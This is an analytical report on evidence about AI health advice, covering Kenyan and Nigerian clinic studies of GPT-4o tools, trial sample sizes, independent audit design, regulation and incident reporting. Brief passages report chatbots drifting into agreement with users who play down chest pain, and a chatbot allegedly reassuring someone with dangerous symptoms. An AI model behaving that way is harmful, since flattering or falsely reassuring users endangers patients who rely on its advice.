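Two of the Kenyan studies seem to contradict each other, but they tested different versions of the same GPT-4o tool at Penda Health. Agweyu and colleagues found harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. They reviewed version 1, as used from July to September 2024, which gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. The other study, which OpenAI helped to run, reported fewer clinical errors and no case in which the advice actively caused harm. It tested version 2, introduced in January 2025, which runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal as the clinician fills in the notes. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning before they can continue. The randomised trial also tested version 2.

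Kenyan physicians judged 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked version 1 of the tool for its full feedback. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 and considered 37 of these major. Clinicians adopted this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, which together make up 58% of the 115. (Sivanathan and colleagues give 59%, probably because they added two rounded percentages.) Clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that could have made their plans safer.

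Inertia could explain much of clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice over good. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits. When the researchers rechecked the major cases, most were omissions, such as advice that endorsed a wrong test or drug the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changes nothing can then count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas adopting good advice requires a change.

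Penda's clinical quality team searched follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient injured by the harmful advice. This is only mildly reassuring, because Penda was checking its own tool and its records could miss a patient who went to another hospital or never came back. Even if the search missed nobody, finding no injuries after 67 adopted recommendations would be compatible with an injury rate of up to about 4.5% in such cases.

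The tool may still have done more good than harm. The physicians had safety concerns about 37% of the notes clinicians wrote before the AI commented, and they judged that its advice reduced a risk in 118 visits. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of those clinicians would have corrected themselves without the advice.

Penda's staff had earlier reviewed 100 outputs of version 1 and found none harmful, a result OpenAI also reports in its account of the project. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be about 3 in 10,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards. If only major concerns count as harmful, that chance rises to about 8%.

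For version 2, Korom and colleagues had independent physicians rate the notes for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Some of this could reflect better notes rather than better care, because the tool also prompts clinicians to record more. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%. In follow-up calls, the share of patients who didn't feel better was slightly lower with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance.

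The randomised trial is stronger evidence. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and family physicians decided whether treatment had failed. Neither group knew which patients' clinicians had used the AI. Failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

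The raw failure rate was slightly lower for clinicians without AI (2.0%) than for those with it (2.2%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because clinics contributed different shares of patients to the two groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group. Both the raw and adjusted differences could be due to chance.

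Experts rated the notes of clinicians with AI as clearly better. The odds that they considered the recorded treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with AI. These ratings are the main support for the University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But when Agweyu and colleagues counted particular decisions, they found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

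### Why users and expert raters can be wrong

In Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients, wrote care plans, read an AI model's comments and revised the plans. A physician then saw each patient separately, provided all the treatment and compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

After 95% of visits, the health workers said the AI had helped them provide better care, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%. The revised plans also included more tests that the physicians thought useless.

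Abaluck and colleagues used laboratory results as a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. They offered tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms and compared the results with the tests the health workers had wanted to order.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive result | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
| Health worker ordered an unneeded test, before and after AI feedback | 52% → 48% | 7% → 11% | 8% → 13% |
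| Health worker missed a positive case, before and after AI feedback | 0.3% → 0.5% | 3.7% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 9.8% |

The AI shifted testing from malaria to the other two conditions without finding significantly more people who were ill. Nearly all the anaemia cases went untested before and after the feedback. The physicians missed as many, but they ordered far fewer unnecessary tests.

Expert ratings depended on whether the expert had met the patient. Academic doctors reviewed the plans for 59 patients from the written notes alone, and found errors in 63% of the original plans and 16 percentage points fewer in the revised ones. The physicians who had examined these patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have understood its long-term risks better, or the physicians on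 site may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up more aggressive treatment. It isn't clear from the study which group was right.

Health workers were also poor at reporting the AI's mistakes. They reported an error after only 0.5% of visits, yet 10 of 18 agreed in a survey at the end that the AI's responses had contained errors. Reporting an error during a visit required a written explanation, which may have discouraged them. They followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

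Raman and colleagues use this study as an example of a proxy that fails to track clinical outcomes. However, the AI's advice never affected anyone's treatment, so the study shows only that one proxy can disagree with another. It is good evidence against relying on user satisfaction, but it can't show whether the revised plans would have left patients healthier.

### How large a trial would have to be

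Care can improve on paper with little or no change in patients' health. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the tool prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. If one in 100 of those errors would have made a treatment fail, the tool would prevent 7 failures in 10,000 visits, and the failure rate would fall from 2.00% to 1.93%.

A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

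patients per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Halving the difference between the rates makes the required trial roughly four times as large, because the formula squares that difference. Only the first row below comes from an actual trial plan.

| What the trial should detect | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failures halved, the Kenyan trial's target | 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
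| Treatment failures in the example above | 2.00% | 1.93% | 620,000 |
| A quarter more hospital admissions and deaths | 0.4% | 0.5% | 70,000 |
| Twice as many of a rare injury | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

Because many patients shared a clinician, the Kenyan team assumed a design effect of 1.5. After also allowing for dropouts, it aimed for 9,000 patients in total.

Hospital admissions and deaths were too rare for a trial of that size to show whether the AI affected them. They occurred in 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the AI could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. Outside analysts calculated that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Agweyu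 and colleagues write in their summary that the AI's assistance "was safe", but the trial could not establish that the two groups were equally safe, as they acknowledge later.

A harm too rare for a trial to detect can still injure many people. Among ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users, one extra injury per 10,000 would mean 30,000 injuries.

### What changes when no clinician is there

Everyone in these studies had already sought care, which almost rules out the failure alleged in Scott Winters's lawsuit, in which a chatbot reassures someone with dangerous symptoms and he stays at home. In Boston, clinic staff had also decided beforehand that none of the patients needed emergency care. They should have screened out Daniel, with his tight chest and aching arm. The Boston study also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and required patients to use a computer rather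 than a phone. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to send real patients to emergency care remains unstudied.

A clinician also gives the model better information. At Penda, the tool worked from notes by someone who could examine the patient, measure blood pressure and ask about other symptoms. A chatbot at home mostly has what the user types, and it may not respond more cautiously when that is very little. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which models given only 20% of the relevant information deferred a decision in 14% of cases, compared with 5% when they had all of it.

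Clinicians caught less bad advice than one might hope, so for people at home, going without that check may matter less than going without an examination, tests and follow-up. The effect of having no clinician also depends on the kind of error. Almost half of the harmful recommendations in the Kenyan records concerned unsuitable medication, which someone at home usually can't get if it requires a prescription. An omitted diagnosis, the next most common problem, is probably more dangerous at home because no one else is looking for it.

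These differences remain in studies of more independent systems. Sivanathan and colleagues discuss a study of an autonomous telemedicine system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of cases where the system passed a confidence threshold, and in 87.0% of the rest. The study excluded patients with several unrelated problems or a very uncertain diagnosis. Agreement with a clinician also doesn't measure what happens to patients' health. In Google's *SymptomAI* study, no clinician took part in the conversations, but the researchers didn't score what people did afterwards.

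The clinic studies may also miss the main benefit that developers claim. If a chatbot persuades someone like Ayrin Santoso's mother to go to hospital, the benefit is that she seeks care at all. A trial that recruits patients at a clinic can't detect this benefit, because its patients have already sought care.

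## How independent audits could measure the advice people receive

Studies in clinics can't show what happens to people who ask a chatbot at home and never see a clinician. An independent audit could come closer to showing this. In such an audit, people whom the developer does not control design the test, run it and publish the results. They would have to reproduce the way people use the product and the product itself, including its hidden instructions, memory and connected records. At present, only the developer can do this on a large scale.

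### One model reached by three routes

To compare the routes, Pu and colleagues at Duke University took 50 patient questions from an online medical consultation service. In April 2026, they put each question to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 three times through both the ChatGPT website and the API, collecting 600 answers. In August, they collected another 126 answers from GPT-5.3 in the health feature. They asked every question in a new conversation with no memory, records or personal settings.

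| Average answer | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.3, health feature | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Share with an emoji | 0.7% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Share with "I can't" or "I cannot" | 10% | 6% | 0.8% | 42% | 25% |
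| Diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals not in the question | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.7 |

With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT users got longer, simpler answers with more lists than researchers got through the API. With GPT-5.4, the ChatGPT answers were harder to read and had fewer lists than the API answers. The new model may not be the only reason for this reversal, because GPT-5.4 also ran with extended reasoning and web search, which GPT-5.3 did not use.

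The medical content of an answer depended more on chance than on whether it came from the API or the app. Repeated answers from the same route overlapped by roughly two-thirds, and switching routes lowered that overlap by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Switching changed the cited sources more. Two GPT-5.4 answers shared 17 to 18% of their cited web pages when they came from the same route, but 11% when they came from different routes.

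Pu and colleagues found no clear effect on which levels of care an answer mentioned, such as self-care or the emergency department. This is a weak test, because GPT-5.4's answers mentioned about four levels each. Two lists of four levels picked at random from five would overlap by 68% on average, close to the 71% measured between routes. Answers to Daniel could mention both antacids and ambulances by either route, but in a different order. The researchers also didn't score whether the advice was right, so they can't tell from their results whether API tests make ChatGPT look safer or more dangerous than it is.

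Outside medicine, API tests tend to overstate how well chatbot apps perform. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave identical questions from nine general benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the app and the API. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The researchers then added hidden instructions to the API requests, using ones that had leaked or circulated publicly, but the average gap, regardless of direction, barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from differences between models rather than the app's settings.

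Turning web search on or off can affect a model's answers as much as the route used to access it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) found that turning on web search lowered GPT-5.3's accuracy on safety and bias questions by up to 8 points. An auditor should therefore test the app itself, with the settings most users have.

### Choosing the questions

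An audit would ideally use questions that people have asked a health chatbot, in their original wording and proportions, but only the companies have these records. The patients in the Duke study were writing to a service where physicians reply, so they may have given more detail than they would give a chatbot. The sample should also include questions about other people, such as a child or parent, because the health feature didn't activate for any of the eight such questions in the Duke study, even when the researchers selected it manually.

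Emergencies are probably a small share of health questions, so a random sample would contain few of them. Auditors can test extra emergencies and then weight the results by how common each kind of question is. Suppose that emergencies make up 1% of real health conversations:

| | Share of real use | Conversations tested | Unsafe answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
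| All other questions | 99% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |

The raw rate is 52 in 2,000, or 2.6%. The weighted rate is about a tenth of that:

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.2% ≈ 0.25%

A critic could quote the first figure and a company the second, both from the same audit. The weighted rate is also less certain than it looks, because four fifths of it comes from two unsafe answers. Two in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.7%. An audit should publish the rate for each kind of question, the weighted total, and the source of the shares of real use.

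### Holding the conversations

The chatbot must be able to ask questions and get answers, so each test case needs a person or a program to play the patient. Simulated patients are cheap, but those in Bean and colleagues' trial did much better than real people with the same cases. Auditors could first give the same few hundred cases to people and simulated patients, then rely on simulation alone for the kinds of case where the two fail about equally often.

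Some patients in the audit should also resist good advice. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues argue in *Testing the Black Box* (2026) that chatbots give stable answers to factual questions, so tests that use those questions can miss a tendency to agree with the user that emerges only later in a conversation. They suggest testing chatbots with a patient who keeps playing down chest pain. An auditor could give Daniel's case to 100 people, tell them to blame the aching arm on gardening if the chatbot asks, and count how many decide to call an ambulance.

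To test how memory and medical records affect the advice, auditors could describe the same symptoms from three accounts: a new one, one with months of earlier chats, and one connected to a medical record that still lists a drug the patient has stopped taking. If the advice differed more between accounts than between repeated runs from one account, the stored material would be the likely cause.

The advice people receive is hard for outside auditors to measure. Gorijavolu and colleagues built user profiles with different locations, beliefs and social circumstances, but they couldn't find out which of these signals the chatbots used, and they couldn't reliably reset a session to a clean state. Their paper describes these obstacles but gives no measurements, so it doesn't show how much health advice varies between users.

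### Judging the answers

Judges shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, but formatting can give it away. An emoji in a GPT-5.3 answer, for example, almost always meant that it came from the app. Auditors can strip the formatting before physicians judge the advice. They should also ask lay readers who see the original what they would do next, because headings and lists may affect whether a reader finds a warning. Auditors should decide in advance how to score conditional advice, because that choice changed the results of the triage tests a great deal.

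AI judges make large audits affordable, but they may have the same blind spots as the chatbot. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) treats this as a problem of correlated errors. If a chatbot misses a danger with probability a, and an AI judge misses it with probability b, the chance that both miss it is:

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If the AI giving advice and the AI judge each miss 10% of dangers independently, they will both miss the same danger 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%. Physicians should therefore read a random sample of the answers that the AI judge passed, as well as the ones it flagged.

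To compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use, auditors could randomly assign people to a chatbot, a search engine or a telephone nurse line. In Bean and colleagues' trial, about 44% of chatbot users chose the right level of care. Detecting a difference between 44% and 50% would take roughly 1,100 people per group, which is practical for a chatbot and a search engine. A nurse line would cost more, and its operator would have to provide extra nurses so that participants calling with invented symptoms didn't delay care for real patients.

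### How many clean conversations it takes

The 3/n limit for a sample without failures follows from assuming that a serious failure has the same probability p in each conversation, and that the conversations are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an audit needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. This number is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Each failure the audit finds raises the number of conversations it needs.

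| Serious failures found | 95% upper limit | Conversations needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

A chatbot that meets the standard can easily fail an audit that allows no failures. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it still has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 conversations. An audit should therefore use a larger sample and allow a few failures.

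Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. If auditors ask 10,000 questions three times each, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the 30,000 answers carry about as much information as 15,000 independent ones. Auditors also need more answers when judges miss failures. If judges catch only 80% of serious failures, an audit that would otherwise need 30,000 clean results needs 37,500.

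An audit's speed may be a bigger problem than its size. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the chat websites and triggering their bot detection. At that pace, 30,000 single questions would take 25 days of continuous testing, and the same number of conversations with five user messages each would take 125 days. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 came out only 38 days after the last update to GPT-5.3 Instant before the Duke study.

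Auditors can test far fewer conversations if they deliberately include extra emergencies. If a system misses none of 300 emergencies, the upper limit on its rate of missed emergencies is 1%. If emergencies make up 1% of all health conversations, the upper limit across all conversations is 1 in 10,000, which would otherwise take 30,000 conversations to establish. However, this method covers only dangers that the auditors knew to look for. It would have missed the man who poisoned himself with bromide, because he started with a question about salt, which would not have been counted as an emergency.

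Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep reviews with new tests after major changes and continuous automated checks. For a health chatbot, this could mean running a few hundred fixed cases every day and repeating the full audit when the answers change.

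Companies could make independent audits easier by publishing version numbers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that many updates happen silently, so a model can change while its name stays the same. Under CHART, a reporting checklist for chatbot studies reproduced in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), researchers should state the model's version, its release date and how they accessed it, but they can report the version only if the company discloses it.

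### Access for outside researchers

Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers provide a research API that reproduces what consumers get, including features such as connected records. Gorijavolu and colleagues propose researcher access programmes and a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Without that promise, a company that detects automated testing could close the researchers' accounts or sue them. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established good practice.

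Tests with invented patients and accounts don't expose anyone's medical history. Collecting real questions puts privacy at risk because an unusual illness can identify someone even without a name. Auditors could read the conversations on the company's premises and take away only rewritten cases. But rewriting can remove the vague or misleading wording that made the original question hard, so auditors would need to check the rewritten cases against the originals.

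Having physicians read each of 30,000 conversations once, at five minutes apiece, would take 2,500 hours and cost $375,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. Paying people to hold the conversations would be much cheaper, about £34,000 if each person held two and was paid at the rate in Bean and colleagues' trial. These sums are small for a company with hundreds of millions of users but could stop a start-up from launching. A sensible rule would require larger audits of products with more users.

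Developers who know an audit's questions can improve their score without improving the advice. To guard against this, auditors can keep the cases secret until the round is over, then publish them so that others can check the work, and write new ones for the next round. If auditors use a research API, a company could also give them better answers than it gives the public. Auditors could check for this by putting a random sample of the same cases through ordinary accounts and comparing the results.

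The replies to the objections about privacy and cost are fairly convincing, because other audits already handle confidential material and the expense is manageable. It is harder to prevent developers from training a chatbot specifically to do well on the audit. Each new set of cases also differs from the last, so auditors would need to reuse some secret cases over several rounds to tell whether the chatbot has improved or the questions have become easier.

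### Who pays the auditor

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades auditors' independence by who controls them. The lowest grade goes to a company reviewing itself, and the next to a second team under the same management. Above that is a separate organisation paid by the company, and the paper places most outside audits of algorithms at this level. The highest grade goes to an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays, and who has an enforceable right of access.

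Evidence from other industries supports the concern about payment. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites strong evidence that auditors who become familiar with a client make more favourable judgements. It finds more mixed evidence for forcing companies to change auditors, because a long-standing auditor also understands the company better. Brundage and colleagues add that AI evaluators may soften their findings to keep access to future models.

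They list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in the market growing. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk. But they would care most about harm that leads to a claim, and someone who stays at home because of bad advice may never connect the advice with the injury. A levy would suit health advice better, provided the regulator, not the companies, chose the auditors.

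*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, had both public and company funding. A grant from the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund paid for the simulations. Microsoft AI paid for the human ratings, and the researcher who ran that part works for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot Health assistant. The paper discloses all this, which helps readers judge it. However, the public grant supported a single study rather than a programme of repeated audits.

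### What the law requires in late 2026

Mount Sinai quoted Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School as saying of consumer health AI that "independent evaluation should be routine, not optional." No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require an independent audit of whether a general chatbot's health advice is correct.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Outside checks | Does it reach health advice? |
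|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed in July; audits start in 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | Not ordinary advice |
| California and New York laws on frontier AI | Enacted | No independent audit | No audit to cover it |
| Draft Great American AI Act (US federal) | Draft from June | Audit of plans for catastrophic risks | Probably not |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | External evaluations of models | Not a main focus so far |
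| EU Digital Services Act | Extra duties for ChatGPT start in January 2027 | Annual audit of compliance and data access for researchers | Possibly |

Illinois is the first US state to require independent safety audits of advanced AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits check whether developers follow the act's rules on catastrophic risk. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or attacks by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Harm to thousands of people who each got bad advice about chest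 pain wouldn't meet this definition.

The Illinois text contains useful rules for a health audit. It gives auditors access to the unredacted documents they need, lets companies require them to read sensitive material on site, and forbids payment that depends on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws don't require independent audits. The federal draft would use outside auditors for plans on catastrophic risks, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care*.

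US rules aimed more directly at health or chatbots leave the same gap. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration is considering whether some generative AI medical devices should have to show competence in their clinical tasks. The agency has received hundreds of comments on its approach (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026) but is still consulting. Any requirement might not cover ChatGPT, since OpenAI says its health product is not for diagnosis or treatment. States have also restricted mental health and companion chatbots, but Tech Policy Press's *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* finds that none of these laws specifically addresses evaluation before release.

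The EU's Digital Services Act offers the most promising legal route. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks that include harm to users' physical and mental well-being by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must also undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. These audits check compliance, so an auditor could approve OpenAI's process for assessing health risks without testing how often ChatGPT's advice is unsafe. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) questions how independent the auditors will be, because platforms appoint them and may be paying the same firms to audit their financial accounts.

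Researchers' right to request data could prove more useful than the audits. Article 40 of the act lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks, including risks to public health (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). They could ask for the mix of health questions that an audit needs to set its weights. OpenAI could still invoke safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*).

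It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it rests on the search function, and that the ordinary chat function might count only as a "related system". If the chat function doesn't count, the act could cover a reply to Daniel that used web search but not one that didn't. The right to data may not help with the health feature, because OpenAI's July release was for adults in the United States.

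## How incident reporting could count harm

Audits can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Drug trials also miss some harms, because they are too small and too short to reveal rare injuries. Medicine therefore also collects reports of suspected harm once a drug or device is on sale. Several channels could in principle take such reports about health chatbots, but each would miss many cases.

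### How medicine collects reports

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's regulator, runs the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Patients and professionals can report a suspected reaction without proving its cause. The MHRA says doctors, pharmacists and scientists then assess the report alongside trial data, published research and data from regulators abroad. A single report is seldom conclusive, but a cluster can lead to an investigation, a new warning or a withdrawal.

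In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about drugs and devices separately. A device manufacturer generally has 30 days to report once it learns that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have 10 working days. Patients and doctors can report voluntarily.

Incident reporting systems are good at revealing problems but poor at measuring how common they are. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of those reports, 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. These percentages are shares of reports, so they don't measure the risk to each patient. The same paper cites a count of 43 recalls among 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. These recalls were possible only because the law treats the products as devices.

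### Why health chatbots usually aren't medical devices

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act excluded some kinds of software from that definition, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026). On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, the FDA issued two guidance documents on these exclusions. According to Foley's *Digital Health Policy*, they show that the FDA intends to relax restrictions on low-risk products.

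MeriTalk reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said "we're not going to outrun that lion" about tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT or Google. These tools are free from FDA regulation only as long as the company doesn't market them as medical-grade, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA*.

The Cures Act exclusion for decision support covers software for health professionals, not advice to patients, so health chatbots stay outside device rules mainly because of what their makers claim. OpenAI says its health product is not for diagnosis or treatment, but Martin argues in *AI in Medicine* that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes referral and diagnosis from symptoms. This is a serious argument, since US regulators can infer intended use from a product's design and marketing as well as its disclaimers. The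 FDA has not acted on it so far. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper could eventually lead to closer monitoring of products after release. The law firm Katten says that manufacturers might have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product. That would help with silent model updates, but only in products that the FDA considers devices. The comment period closed on 19 October, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

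Britain makes a similar distinction. General-purpose models are unlikely to be medical devices if their developers claim no medical use, while models adapted for medical purposes probably are, according to MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). In January 2026, a health minister confirmed that ChatGPT and similar public apps are not regulated as medical technologies (Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health* (2026)). *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026) reported that same month that OpenAI was holding ChatGPT Health back from Britain and the EU until it had dealt with extra compliance requirements.

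Oddly, a British user can therefore ask ordinary ChatGPT the same question about chest pain without any medical device rules applying. Intended purpose is a weak basis for deciding which software to regulate when the software will discuss almost anything. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* acknowledges that a manufacturer's intentions do not always determine what a language model produces.

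### Where a report could go

Suppose that a chatbot recommends an antacid to Daniel, he waits until morning, and the heart attack permanently damages his heart.

| Channel | Who reports | Would it capture Daniel's case in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals must; others may | Only if someone volunteers a report about a product the FDA doesn't regulate |
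| Yellow Card | Device manufacturers must; others may | Possibly, if Daniel or his doctor thinks of it |
| US patient safety organisations | Healthcare providers may | Yes, if the hospital learns about the chat, but in confidence |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone may | Yes, if someone submits it |
| OECD incident monitor | Nobody; it draws on news articles | Only if the press covers it |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must | Perhaps, if it happened in the EU and the company found out |
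| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers must | No |

The Yellow Card scheme has the most suitable definition of an incident. According to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*, the scheme has a dedicated service for software and AI, and counts any event that "caused (or almost caused) an injury" or affected someone's treatment or diagnosis. The scheme's guidance also mentions symptom checkers whose output may lead a user not to seek medical advice, as happens to Daniel.

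The strongest duties apply only to medical devices. Since June 2025, device manufacturers in Great Britain have had to report serious incidents, investigate them and watch for increases in minor ones, as *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025) sets out. OpenAI has no such duty for ordinary ChatGPT. Organisations that use devices don't have to report incidents either, although the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Reporting safety issues about medical devices to the MHRA* calls reporting essential.

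Patient safety organisations collect reports from US healthcare providers under a 2005 federal law that keeps the reports confidential. This makes it easier for a hospital to admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the cases. A person who never reaches a provider won't appear in the reports.

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public. Reiter points out that its coverage is very uneven because no government requires people to report incidents and few people know the database exists. The OECD monitor includes Sam Nelson's death only because journalists had written about him.

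Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. But the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A general assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, and for AI that counts as a medical device, injury reports fall mainly under the device rules.

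Since August 2025, a separate duty under Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under the Act, these include a single death, or serious harm to one person's health, that an AI system caused directly or indirectly. On a plain reading, Daniel's heart attack could qualify. But the company would have to learn about it and accept that its model was involved, and the public might never see the report.

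The two American state laws set a much higher threshold for what must be reported. SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from 1 January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 reserves the term for events such as a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or the theft or loss of control of a model that leads to injury. The RAISE Act takes the same approach. A bad answer from a model does not count as loss of control under these laws.

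Reports of adverse drug reactions can miss a chatbot's role in the harm. Etkin and Joralemon describe a test in which ChatGPT found no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart drug, although taking them together can cause dangerously low blood pressure. If a patient collapsed after following that advice, the doctor could well file a report naming both drugs, but would mention the chatbot only if they had asked where the advice came from.

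### ECRI's top hazard

ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, above a sudden loss of hospital computer systems and substandard or fake medical products. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* explains that ECRI chooses topics using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests of devices.

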